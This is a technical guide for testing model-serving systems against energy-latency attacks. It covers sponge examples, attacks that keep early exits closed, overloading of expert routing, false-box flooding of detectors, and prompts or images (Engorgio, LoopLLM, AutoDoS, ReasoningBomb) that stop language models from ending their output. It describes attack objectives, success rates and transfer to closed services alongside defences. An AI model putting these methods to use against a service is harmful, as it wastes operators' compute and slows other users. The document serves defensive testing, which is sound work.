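| Entry | What the tester writes down | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Delivery route, the attacker's access and knowledge, expensive stage | Would a real attacker have this access? |
| System | Model version, hardware, server software, settings, output limit, timeouts, active defences | Do they match the deployed service? |
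| Baseline | Selection rule, number of benign requests, their median, mean and 95th percentile | Did the tester fix the rule before seeing the attacked costs? |
| Cost per request | Tokens or operations, seconds and joules, with and without the attack; share of answers at the limit | Do the absolute figures give the stated factors? |
| Whole system | Normal time T, stage share f, deadline D, measured end-to-end factor, missed deadlines and lateness | Is the measured factor close to 1 + f(A − 1)? If not, why? |
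| Other users | Workload, number of runs, median, 95th and 99th percentile latency, goodput, refusals | Did the same workload run with and without the attack? |
| Attempts | Every attack tried, the failures, and how the tester chose the examples shown | Does the average include the failures? |
| Attacker's cost | Preparation, cost per attempt, success rate, number of reuses | Are both sides' costs in the same unit? |

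## Testing models that can skip part of their computation

Some models use less computation than their size suggests because they skip work on easy inputs. An attacker can prevent this skipping, but for an input of fixed size the increase in computation is limited. If a model normally uses a fraction c of its full computation on a request, the amplification factor can't exceed 1/c. A network that usually does a quarter of its full computation can be made to do four times as much, while one that skips 5% can be made to do only about 5% more. An operator can estimate c by running ordinary requests with skipping on and off, without having to find an attack.

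### Sponge examples on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues designed sponge examples to remove two kinds of savings in computation. Common words make few tokens and ordinary sentences get short translations, so for text models they searched for strings that make many tokens and lead to long outputs. Image classifiers usually scale every picture to the same size, so an attacker can't add work by enlarging the input. For these models they tried to produce fewer zero activations, so that a chip that skips zeros would have to do more computation.

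Their main search method is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random inputs, runs each one through the model and records how much computation, time or energy it uses. The tenth that use the most become parents. For text, the algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some words at random and repeats the process. An attacker who can see inside the model scores each candidate by its estimated number of operations, and one who can't uses the measured time or energy.

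For images, they also tried a gradient search, which calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activations. It maximises

Σ ‖a_l‖₂, summed over all layers l

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l and ‖a_l‖₂ is its length as a vector. They didn't use this method on text because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

The measurements come from an Intel Xeon CPU, an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti GPU and a simulated chip that skips zeros. The simulator counts operations and converts them into energy. It assigns 3.7 picojoules to a multiplication and 1,950 to a read from main memory, so avoiding a read saves far more energy than avoiding a multiplication.

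Shumailov and colleagues' main results support their claim that sponge examples frequently increase language models' energy use and running time about thirtyfold, but only for some tasks. Across 13 combinations of task and input length, GPU energy rose by a factor of 1.1 to 31, with a median of 4.3. Three of the four translation models reached factors of 26 to 31. On two tasks where the model only classifies a short text, the factor never exceeded 2.2. A classifier returns one label, so the attack can add input tokens but can't lengthen the output.

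Random strings used 1.4 to 2.8 times as much GPU energy as natural sentences on the translation models, which makes them an easy first test. Crafted strings evolved on one translation model raised the time or energy use of three others, which the attacker had never queried, by 1.6 to 3.3 times. With full access to the target model, the increase was 26 to 43 times, depending on the hardware and the measure.

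In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues attacked Microsoft Azure's translation service without knowing anything about its model. They limited each input to 50 characters and scored inputs by response time. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, and the slowest crafted input took about 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold difference compares the slowest crafted input with the average for ordinary text, so it doesn't describe a typical crafted input. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, which probably explains much of the delay. The experiments took around 200,000 queries, and inputs that had caused long delays sometimes got fast responses later, perhaps because Azure had cached the answers.

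The results on images were much weaker. Shumailov and colleagues report that, across seven image classifiers, the simulated chip used 1–3% more energy on sponge examples than on natural photographs, a difference too small to observe reliably on a GPU. Gu and colleagues note that a later study, which introduced the weight-tampering attack SkipSponge, found at most about 3% extra energy on the image classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original results. Both sets of figures suggest that crafted images increase energy use very little. The later study doesn't weaken the translation results, because most of the extra energy there comes from additional tokens.

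In principle, however, an attack could raise the energy used on images by well over 3%. On natural photographs, the classifier ResNet-18 used 87.1% of the energy it would need on a chip that skips nothing, so an attack could add up to about 15%. DenseNet-161 used 71.1%, which leaves room for an increase of up to 41%, but the search found an increase of only 2.2%. It may have missed inputs that use more energy. The sum that the gradient search maximises can grow when active neurons become more active, even if the number of zeros stays the same. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) found this objective unsuitable for making more neurons active when an attacker tampers with training, though that finding may not apply to crafted inputs.

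Random noise is a poor test for image classifiers, because all seven used less energy on it than on natural photographs. Gu and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis in which uniform images acted as sponge examples without any search, so a tester could start with those.

Attacks can do more damage to the efficiency of spiking networks, because these networks pass information as brief pulses and, on chips built for them, each pulse triggers computation. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes attacks that flip individual events in the recordings these networks receive. Gu and colleagues report that changes tailored to each recording raised the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times and preserved at least 98% of the predictions. A single fixed pattern raised operations by only 1.09 to 1.24 times and changed more predictions, but an attacker could reuse it on every input. The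 researchers estimated energy from operation counts and did not measure it on a chip.

### Keeping early exits closed

Ordinary attacks on image classifiers try to cause wrong answers. They often fail to slow a network with early exits, because the network can still stop early when it is confident in a wrong answer. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) found that some of these attacks even made such networks stop sooner. The paper's own attack, DeepSloth, instead tries to keep the network from becoming confident enough to stop early.

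Let F_i(x + v) be the probabilities that exit i gives for an image x with added noise v, and let u be the distribution that gives every class the same probability. DeepSloth looks for noise that minimises

Σ L(F_i(x + v), u), summed over the early exits

where L, the cross-entropy, measures how far the probabilities are from u. A cap on the change to each pixel keeps the noise faint. With ten classes, the attack pushes every probability towards 10%, the lowest confidence a ten-way classifier can have. No exit passes its threshold, and the image runs through every layer.

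Hong and colleagues score how well a network uses its exits on a scale from 0 to 1, called efficacy. The score is the area under a curve that shows what share of inputs has left the network by each fraction of its full computation. One minus the score is therefore roughly the average computation per input, as a share of the maximum. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, DeepSloth lowered the score of a VGG-16-based network from 0.77 to 0.01. Average computation rose from about 23% of the maximum to 99%, a factor of 4.3. Accuracy fell from 88% to 13%, which an operator would notice, but a variant of the attack kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02.

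The delay can grow more than the computation if a small device handles easy images and sends the rest to the cloud. Hong and colleagues tested this arrangement on another network, MSDNet, with everything up to its first exit on the device. They estimated that a round trip to a nearby cloud server adds about 11 milliseconds.

| Dataset | Images sent to the cloud normally | Images sent under attack | Average latency normally | Average latency under attack |
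|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | About 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | About 11 ms |

The latency rose about twentyfold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. Hong and colleagues summarise the result as an amplification of "1.5–5×", which is the latency added to the victim's system divided by the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker's GPU spends on each image, not the slowdown. (The rounded latencies give about 1.8 and 5.3.) The increase was smaller on Tiny ImageNet because the device already sent two-thirds of those images to the cloud, leaving less room for latency to rise.

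DeepSloth requires the attacker to alter each image before the model receives it, for example through a compromised camera. The strongest version also requires knowledge of the network, and calculating the noise takes more computation than the victim uses to process the image. Using one noise pattern for all images avoids the repeated calculation but has a smaller effect. One such pattern lowered the VGG-16 network's score from 0.77 to 0.62, which raises the average computation by about 65%. Noise calculated on MSDNet lowered the VGG-16 network's score to 0.63, but noise calculated on the VGG-16 network barely affected MSDNet.

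Training the network on attacked images gives partial protection. When Hong and colleagues trained on DeepSloth images, the score under attack rose from 0.01 to 0.44, so an attacked image used about 56% of the full computation. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to 72%, a large loss for most services. Hong and colleagues suggest that a defender may instead need to flag users whose inputs bypass the exits unusually often.

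Text models with early exits are also vulnerable. Gu and colleagues report slowdowns of up to five times for the language model BERT and three related models. They also cite a study in which attacks meant only to reduce BERT's accuracy also slowed it, although Hong and colleagues saw the reverse in several image tests. Testers should therefore record exit depth during accuracy attacks too. Some image models save computation by dropping unimportant parts of a picture. An attack called DeSparsify made such models keep every part, which raised their computation by 44–100%.

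### Sending every token to the same experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the saving at risk comes from sharing the experts among several GPUs, since the arithmetic per token hardly varies. Huang and colleagues calculate how uneven the work can become:

maximum imbalance = min(k, E_d) / (k / D)

Here k is the number of experts each token uses, D is the number of GPUs and E_d is the number of experts on each GPU. The result is the busiest GPU's work divided by its fair share. Mixtral-8x7B on eight GPUs has one expert per GPU and uses two for each token, so the maximum is 1 / (2/8) = 4. Qwen3-30B-A3B has sixteen experts per GPU and uses eight for each token, so its maximum is 8.

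The router is trained to spread ordinary text evenly over the experts, but usually nothing enforces this balance once the model is in service. RepetitionCurse, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses prompts that repeat one token many times, and the attacker needs no access to the model beyond sending it these prompts. The internal representations of the repeated tokens become almost identical, so the router sends nearly all of them to the same few experts and overloads the GPUs that hold them.

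Huang and colleagues tested 13 models with batches of real user requests. On eight GPUs, replacing half of the requests with repetitive ones made Mixtral take 1.61 times as long to produce the first token. Users with ordinary requests in the same batch waited just as long. When the whole batch was repetitive, Mixtral took 2.48 times as long. In the same two tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.12 and 1.22 times as long on eight GPUs, and 1.53 and 2.15 times as long on 32.

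These factors are well below the maximum imbalance for two reasons. Running the experts takes up only part of the time to the first token. The attacker also can't choose which experts the repeated token reaches, and in some layers those experts happen to be on different GPUs.

The survey by Gu and colleagues gives a higher figure for Mixtral, 3.06 times, as a rise in end-to-end latency. The figure comes from a separate test in which Huang and colleagues sent long prompts to commercial services and asked for a single token of output. Repetitive prompts took 4.9 times as long as normal ones on average, and 3.06 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. An outside tester can't see how many GPUs the provider used or confirm that routing caused the delay. For GPT-OSS-20B the lower end was 2.40, twice the factor of 1.20 that Huang and colleagues measured on their own eight GPUs. Larger clusters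 or other differences in how a provider handles repetitive prompts could explain the gap, so the controlled results are better evidence about routing.

The 2026 survey describes a second attack on expert routing, Misrouter, which also works without access to the model and raises latency by 2 to 4 times. This figure is hard to apply to another service without knowing the number of GPUs and how the experts are placed.

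An operator can place the experts that receive repeated tokens on different GPUs. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, this reduced the average bottleneck score of DeepSeek-V2-Lite by 36.7% on 16 GPUs. It didn't help Llama-4-Scout, which uses a single expert per token, because that expert is always on one GPU. Software that moves experts between GPUs as load changes can also help, but it may act only about every ten minutes, and a burst of repetitive prompts can cause a bottleneck before the next adjustment. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of GPUs that share the experts until better balancing is available.

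### False boxes in an object detector

An object detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, and a filter called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide the filter's work into four steps: it discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest, measures the overlap of each pair and deletes the duplicates. With n boxes there can be n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an attacker adds noise that creates thousands of false boxes. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the number of boxes entering the filter largely determines its running time, while the number that survive hardly matters. Gu and colleagues report that their attack can make an image take ten times as long to process.

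An independent re-test casts doubt on how much these attacks matter in practice. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues introduce a test framework called EVADE and report "very limited negative effects" in realistic deployments. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered the four attacks with public code, including Overload, on 15 models from the YOLO family of detectors. The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so the attacker must know the exact target. Noise patterns meant for reuse on any image failed when the dataset changed, even from one collection of driving scenes to another.

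The detectors also limit the number of boxes they pass to the filter, to 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. Monteuuis and colleagues timed the filter on artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. With the filter on a GPU, the attacks couldn't produce enough boxes to exceed those budgets. On a CPU, an attack on YOLOv5 could cause a delay of 2 seconds, while the lower limit in YOLOv8 kept the delay under 500 milliseconds. The researchers inferred these results from timing curves and known limits, and didn't run every attack on every device. They also left out DetStorm, a projector-based attack with reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds, because its code isn't public.

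The limits in YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 are admission caps, which restrict the work entering a stage. The software that runs these detectors also has an emission cap, which restricts the results leaving a stage and is set to 300 boxes by default. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered it to 10, the number of boxes reported under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. Gu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the filter did less work, because it compares boxes before the emission cap applies. With 8,000 boxes, it may compare 32 million pairs whether it reports 300 boxes or 10. An admission cap of 1,000 would reduce that to about 500,000.

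An emission cap still reduces the work of the next stage, because a tracker that receives at most ten boxes per frame has less to match. False objects can nevertheless accumulate in the tracker's list over many frames, so it also needs its own admission caps. In their TrackShield defence, Gu and colleagues set these caps at the 99th percentile of the work in clean frames from the same video. A fleet of cars would need a broader sample, because a cap learned on a quiet road could make the tracker discard real pedestrians in a crowded street.

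Some newer detectors have no overlap filter and always evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes. The attack in *TrackFlood* left the running time of such detectors within 1% of normal but still slowed the tracker behind them. With faint noise and the ByteTrack tracker, the whole pipeline took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and never missed its 33-millisecond deadline. Noise four times as strong slowed a pipeline with another tracker by a factor of up to 13.5. Replacing the filter removes one slow stage, but the next stage still needs testing.

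### Deciding whether a service is exposed

An operator can answer this mostly from the deployment's settings and a few measurements on ordinary traffic.

| Saving | The service is exposed if | What to measure | Ceiling for that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | Its chip and software skip scattered zeros | Energy with skipping on and off | Energy with skipping off, divided by normal energy |
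| Early exits or dropped tokens | The model decides at run time how much to compute | Average share of the full computation | One divided by that share |
| Experts shared among GPUs | GPUs must wait for the busiest one | Load on each GPU, layer by layer | The maximum imbalance from the formula |
| Few boxes to filter | The detector has an overlap filter | Filter time with normal traffic and at the admission cap | Time at the cap, divided by normal time |

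If the ceiling is low enough for the service to meet its deadline and budget, the operator can skip the search for crafted inputs. The ceiling covers only one stage, so the operator needs the end-to-end formula, 1 + f(A − 1), to calculate the effect on the whole request. Split systems need a separate calculation, because sending an image to the cloud can add far more delay than running the extra layers.

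An ordinary GPU doesn't skip scattered zeros. A dense model (one that uses all its weights for every input) therefore has a c close to 1 on such a GPU, and inputs that produce fewer zeros can add little to its computation. A team that runs a dense image classifier this way can give sponge examples a low priority. For a dense language model, the team can leave out the zero-activation test but still has to test for long outputs.

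A model can become vulnerable to these attacks when the operator moves it to a chip that skips zeros, and a mixture-of-experts model can become more vulnerable when the operator spreads it over more GPUs. The operator should therefore repeat these measurements whenever the hardware or serving software changes, even if the model stays the same.

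## Testing whether inputs can keep a model from stopping

An attack that stops a model from saving computation can add back only the amount the model was saving, whereas an attack that prolongs text generation can add computation until the model reaches its output limit. A tester therefore needs to know how easily an input can keep the model from producing the end token.

### Stopping as a chance taken at each step

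At every step, the model gives the end token some probability p. If p is the same at every step, the share of answers that reach an output limit of L tokens is

(1 − p)^L

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing the end token at each step. Half the answers stop immediately, and only about one in a thousand reaches ten tokens. The model calculates its probabilities from scores called logits, and lowering the end token's logit by 10 divides its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The chance of stopping falls to about 0.0045% per step, and 91% of answers run to a limit of 2,048 tokens.

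A much smaller push is enough against an ordinary service, where the end token is already unlikely at most steps. If answers average about 400 tokens, p is 1/400:

| Fall in the end token's logit | Chance of stopping at each step | Answers that reach 2,048 tokens | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.6% | About 400 |
| 2.3 | 0.025% | 60% | About 1,600 |
| 4.6 | 0.0025% | 95% | About 2,000 |

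Real models don't stop at a constant rate. The end token is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and much likelier once the answer looks complete. If the chance at step i is p_i, the share of answers that reach the limit is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_L). A single step with even odds halves that share, however low the other chances are. An attacker who sends prompts must therefore make the end token unlikely at every point where the answer could naturally finish, or keep the answer from getting to such a point. (Someone who can alter the weights can suppress the end token directly.)

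Sampling settings also affect the chance of stopping. The service divides all logits by a number called the temperature, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. In the even-odds example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 after the logit has fallen by 10 reduces the share of answers that reach the limit from 91% to 61%, if we treat all the other tokens as a single alternative. A service that always picks the most likely token stops only when the end token ranks first. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can reduce the end token's chance to exactly zero.

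### Changing a letter or a word

*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) lengthens a model's outputs through changes to the input that can look like typing errors. It extends NMTSloth, an earlier tool that did the same for translation models only.

The tool first looks for the input token that most affects the output length. If it has access to the weights, it calculates how a small change to each input token would alter the probabilities of the end token and the originally chosen token at every output position. It tries to lower both, because an output that keeps its original wording tends to end where it did before. Without the weights, it deletes one input token at a time and checks which deletion changes the output length most. It then tries inserting a character, swapping the token for another or replacing it with a word that fits the same grammar, and keeps the version that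 produces the longest output.

In one example, adding one letter to a German word raised a translation model's running time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. Across nine models, changing one character or token increased average latency by 325% to 3,244%. Six of the nine are translation models, and all are small or old by current standards. In a later test, the method was much less effective on newer chat models. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* reports that Vicuna-7B averaged 273 tokens on these inputs and 313 on ordinary ones, and suggests that recent models tolerate typing errors better.

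Feng and colleagues also collected the configuration files of 20,543 public models. Of these, 14,266 set a maximum length, ranging from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and none set a maximum running time. Operators who deploy a public model may therefore need to set a time limit themselves.

They argue that a low output limit is impractical because it would truncate good answers. In a collection of United Nations documents, the median Russian translation of a Chinese passage had 42 tokens, so a limit of 42 would cut off about half of the translations. But the longest had 180, so a limit of 200 would cut off none. Most of the models with a configured limit that Feng and colleagues describe allow more than 300 tokens. The argument holds for very low limits but is much weaker for a limit that an operator sets from the lengths of real answers.

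### Optimising a prompt against the end token

Engorgio builds a prompt from scratch. Since a gradient search doesn't work directly on text, it lets each position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the dictionary. Engorgio adjusts the weights over the whole context, covering both the prompt and the planned answer, and finally turns the first 32 positions into actual tokens. The adjustment minimises

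Σ P_i(end) + λ Σ H(w_{i+1}, P_i), summed over all positions i

where P_i is the model's prediction for the next position, w_{i+1} is the mixture planned for it, and H, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the two agree. The first sum penalises the end token everywhere, since nobody knows in advance where it would appear. The second keeps the planned answer close to what the model would write by itself, which makes the real answer more likely to follow the plan. λ balances the two and is normally 1. On LLaMA-7B, the first sum alone brought 80% of answers to the limit, and the two together brought 94%.

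The researchers tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or earlier. They report that attacks with full access to the model made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long. Outputs from Samantha, a chat model, grew from 314 to 3,952 tokens, with a limit of 4,096. Simply asking Samantha for a longer answer made its answers shorter. Llama-2-7B's outputs grew by only a quarter, from 819 to 1,024 tokens, because its ordinary answers already came close to the limit of 1,024. Token counts for both models include the prompt.

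The results for chat models depend heavily on the temperature, so a test at only one temperature can make a model look safe or badly exposed. At 0.1, the setting used for the headline figures, 98% of StableLM's answers and 90% of Samantha's reached the limit. At 0.7, the shares were 33% and 24%. Most answers were either short or close to the limit. In some of the short ones, the model replied that it didn't understand, so the researchers put an ordinary instruction in front of the crafted tokens and optimised the two together. This raised StableLM's share at 0.7 to 83%.

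Prompts made for one model worked less well on another, though the drop was sometimes small. Koala, a chat model, reached the length limit in 100% of its answers to prompts made on Koala itself, 96% for prompts made on Vicuna, another chat model, and 21% for prompts made on LLaMA-7B. An operator who serves an unmodified open model should plan for the success rate of an attacker with full access, because attackers can download the same weights. Private fine-tuning offers some protection, but it's hard to say how much without testing.

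### Starting a loop

The longer an answer gets, the harder it is for a short prompt to keep the end token's probability low. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the model repeat itself. Each token depends on the text before it, so once a phrase has appeared several times, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the phrase's next word, leaving very little for the end token.

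Repetition in the prompt wasn't enough to trap chat models, which often treated it as irrelevant. A few repetitions in the answer were. LoopLLM therefore adds a repetitive suffix to an ordinary question and adjusts it until the model copies the pattern into its answer. It minimises

−(1/N) Σ log [P_i(t₁) + … + P_i(t_c)], summed over the N output positions

where t₁ to t_c are the tokens of the repeated phrase. This number falls when the model gives those tokens more probability anywhere in the answer.

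Li and colleagues tested the attack on 12 open chat models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. With a suffix that repeats a single token, it reached 70% to 100% of the maximum output length. Their claim that it reaches over 90% holds for eight of the models. In the same tests, 46% to 100% of prompts counted as successes, compared with 8% to 32% for LLMEffiChecker and 1% to 10% for Engorgio.

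Li and colleagues scored the prompts generously, running each one 16 times and counting it as a success if more than 12.5% of the runs, meaning at least three, reached the limit. A prompt that reaches the limit in one run out of five would pass about 65% of the time. A success rate of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of answers reached the limit, although the average lengths suggest that on the most vulnerable models, most successful prompts reached it far more often than one run in five.

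Engorgio's poor results are also hard to reconcile with the original ones. In the original tests on Vicuna-7B, 60% of answers reached the limit, whereas Li and colleagues counted 1% of prompts as successes. They suspect that the template separating the user's text from the model's answer is responsible, and Engorgio did reach 74% and 82% on two models without a template. But the original tests of chat models also used templates, so other differences, such as the temperature or the limit, may matter too. One team's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well the same method will work on another deployment.

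Li and colleagues attacked models they couldn't inspect by optimising a suffix on two sizes of Llama 3 together. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the attack succeeded on 43% of prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average answer grew from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 and from 437 to 894 on Gemini, so the cost per prompt rose 2.7-fold and 2-fold. Neither model is still current, but the result shows that closed weights alone didn't prevent the attack. The effect was much weaker than on the open models they attacked directly.

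### Asking a question that really needs a long answer

An attacker can prolong a model's output without confusing it, by asking readable questions with many parts. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoDoS, which writes such questions without access to the target's weights. One language model splits a broad question into separate sub-questions and expands each one. Another then rewrites the accompanying instructions, using feedback on how fully a test model answered, until the test model covers more than 95% of the parts or reaches its output limit. The instructions also state a modest word count to make the request look harmless, but demand so much detail that the model exceeds that count.

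The end token stays unlikely because the task isn't finished. AutoDoS drove GPT-4o-mini to its limit of 16,384 tokens, and Qwen-7B and Ministral-8B to 8,192. Across the models, answers were more than seven times as long as ordinary ones. *Crabs* reports a slowdown of over 250 times, but that figure comes from a simulated server under heavy parallel load and doesn't measure how much longer one answer becomes. In the same simulation, the average time to complete a request rose 18-fold, from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds.

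Prompts transferred well between models, but unevenly. A prompt tuned on GPT-4o reached the limit on eight of nine models and came within about 100 tokens of it on the ninth. One tuned on Llama-8B reached the limit on seven, but produced 1,175 tokens on Ministral-8B and only 10 on GPT-4o-mini. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may summarise where these wrote everything out. A test of one or two such prompts could easily miss the problem.

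### Using an image

A model that answers questions about pictures generates text in the same way, and an altered picture can make its answer longer. Altering a picture is in one respect easier than altering text, because the attacker can follow the gradients directly.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, search for faint noise with three aims. The first is to lower the average probability of the end token over the whole answer. The second is to push each prediction towards giving every token the same probability, which leads the answer away from its usual wording. The third is to make the model's internal representations of the output tokens differ from one another, which encourages varied text. An algorithm adjusts the balance between the three aims during the search, because progress is faster on some than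 on others.

On 1,000 pictures from each of two collections, the attack made captions 7.87 and 8.56 times as long on average. In its main form, the attack needs full access to the model. The four models tested are small and old, ranging from BLIP, with 224 million parameters, to two built on a language model with 7 billion. The longer captions also described things that weren't in the picture, which users might notice. In their 2026 study, Ni and colleagues altered image and prompt together and slowed BLIP-2 far more than the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so results from the older models are a doubtful guide to current ones.

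Verbose Images and LoopLLM both produce long answers, but Verbose Images does so by making the text less predictable and LoopLLM by making it more predictable. A defence that looks only for repetition will therefore miss the Verbose Images attack.

### Running the test on a real service

The tester first sends a few hundred ordinary requests and uses the codes for why generation stopped to record what share of answers reach the output limit. That share was 0% to 4% for the chat models that Li and colleagues tested, but 69% for Llama-2-7B, a base model, in the Engorgio tests with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

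The tester should next try prompts from published attacks. Engorgio, LoopLLM, AutoDoS and Verbose Images all have publicly released code. If the service runs an open model, the tester should generate the prompts or images on those exact weights. For a closed model, the tester can use prompts made on several open models, and multi-part questions like those in AutoDoS. Plain requests to count or repeat something make a useful control. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a counting request with no optimisation produced an average of 6,578 tokens from Qwen-7B and 112 from GPT-4o-mini.

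All of these should go through the service as customers use it, with its own template, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and sampling settings. A secret system prompt isn't a reliable defence. In Engorgio's tests on base models with unseen instructions, LLaMA-30B still ran to the limit 96% of the time, though OPT-1.3B did so only 58% of the time. If customers can choose the temperature, the tester should try several values. LoopLLM succeeded on 84% of prompts for one model at a temperature of 0.6 and 61% at 1.2.

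Each prompt needs repeated runs because sampling is random. If a prompt reaches the limit in a share q of runs, the chance that none of n runs reaches it is (1 − q)^n. With q at 10%, that chance is about 19% for 16 runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring it below 5%. If none of 300 runs reaches the limit, the true share for that prompt is probably below 1%. The tester should report the share for each prompt separately, because an average could hide a prompt that works every time, and an attacker would use that prompt.

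Running 50 prompts 30 times each produces 1,500 answers, which would cost $9,600 at $6.40 apiece if they all ran to GPT-6 Astra's output limit of 128,000 tokens. A first pass with a limit of 8,000 tokens would cost at most $600 for output. The tester can then rerun only the prompts that reached that limit, this time with the full limit, because an answer that passes 8,000 tokens may still stop long before 128,000. For a reasoning model, the log should record reasoning tokens separately from the visible answer, since needless reasoning can use up the limit before the answer begins.

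### False alarms, repetition checks and perplexity filters

An alarm that goes off whenever an answer reaches the limit can flag far more ordinary requests than attacks. If 2% of 100,000 ordinary requests and 95% of 100 hostile ones reach the limit, the alarm goes off 2,095 times, and only 95 of those, or about 5%, are attacks. Blocking users for long answers would therefore mostly punish legitimate customers. The Engorgio paper points out that someone working on a large codebase may often need very long answers, and that an attacker can mix hostile requests with normal ones or spread them over several accounts.

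Repetition is a better sign, but only of some attacks. Li and colleagues tried a rule that stops generation when the same token appears too many times in a row. On Llama3-8B, it cut the success rate of the single-token attack from 93% to 14%, but the rate for the version that repeats a five-token phrase fell only from 79% to 76%. A rule that looks for repeated phrases should catch more, though an attacker can use longer ones. Phrases of ten random tokens still succeeded on about 40% to 50% of prompts for two models.

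A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the answer. This should weaken phrase loops too, and it makes the end token relatively more likely. It also penalises legitimate repetition, such as brackets in a program or column names in a table, so an operator should measure its effect on ordinary answers as well as on attacks. It can't do much against AutoDoS, whose answers are long but not repetitive.

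Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. A filter can reject prompts with a very high score, which suits the jumbled tokens of Engorgio. Li and colleagues compared the average perplexity of prompts with the average entropy of the answers, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token:

| Input | Perplexity of the prompt | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
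| Ordinary | 69 | 0.278 |
| LLMEffiChecker | 4,122 | 0.263 |
| Engorgio | 6,728 | 0.285 |
| LoopLLM, one token | 42 | 0.082 |
| LoopLLM, five-token phrase | 125 | 0.147 |

Ordinary prompts vary so widely in perplexity that a perplexity filter is a less practical defense against the first two attacks than the averages suggest. When the Engorgio researchers set a filter strict enough to stop their prompts, it also rejected between 4.3% and 18.6% of legitimate ones, depending on the model. Nine-tenths of the legitimate prompts they tested were machine translations into other languages, so a filter might reject fewer on an English-only service.

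LoopLLM's repetitive prompts pass such a filter easily. The answers they produce have unusually low entropy, so a service could stop generating when the entropy settles near zero. Li and colleagues expect this check to need substantial extra computation, but the server already has the probabilities at each step, so it seems worth measuring how much before ruling the check out. The check could also cut off legitimate answers, because low entropy is normal when a model copies out a document or fills in a form.

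Neither check helps much with AutoDoS. Its prompts are readable, with a perplexity far below that of jumbled prompts, and when Zhang and colleagues had the target models judge their own answers, the models mostly classed them as benign. That verdict is reasonable, because a student could ask the same question in good faith. For requests like these, an operator has to decide how long an answer it will pay for, whoever is asking.

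## Testing reasoning models for needless thinking

Reasoning models make it harder to judge how much output is worth paying for, because customers may never see most of it. These models generate their reasoning before the answer, and they tend to produce more of it when a question looks difficult. An attacker may therefore be able to lengthen the output just by asking a question that looks difficult, without suppressing the end token or starting a loop.

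Tests for needless thinking have no obvious normal amount of reasoning to use as a baseline. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Qwen3-32B used an average of 12,662 tokens per question, and Nemotron-3-Nano used 23,191. The same model can also vary widely between runs. On short factual questions, Nemotron averaged 4,464 tokens, but the longest and shortest of three answers to the same question differed by about 7,700 tokens on average.

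At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 23,191 tokens would cost $1.16, although an AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits.

### How ReasoningBomb writes its puzzles

ReasoningBomb trains the language model Qwen3-8B to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has a free or flat-fee plan and can't see the target's weights but can train against an open model.

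The puzzle writer trains in two stages. It first learns from 100 example puzzles for each of the length limits 128, 256 and 512 tokens. It then writes eight puzzles at a time, each puzzle gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring puzzles more likely.

The obvious score is the number of tokens that a model uses on the puzzle, but measuring it takes longer as the puzzles get better. In one test, the time per puzzle rose from 23 to 191 seconds. Liu and colleagues predict the length instead. They pass the puzzle once through an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and take the numbers that represent its last token in the final layer. From these, a small network predicts ℓ, the logarithm of one plus the number of reasoning tokens. The score is

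R = (ℓ − 6)/2 + (1 − s)

where s is the puzzle's average similarity to the other seven. A prediction of about 400 tokens adds nothing to the score, 3,000 tokens add one point and 22,000 add two. A puzzle over the length limit scores zero. A separate penalty keeps the writer close to the model that came out of the first stage, so the puzzles stay readable.

The similarity term keeps the writer from repeating the same puzzle. It lowered the average similarity from 0.99 to 0.54. Liu and colleagues say that varied puzzles stop a server from saving work by reusing its KV cache. But reuse would save very little, because it only avoids processing a short prompt. Variety probably helps the attacker more by making the puzzles harder to block.

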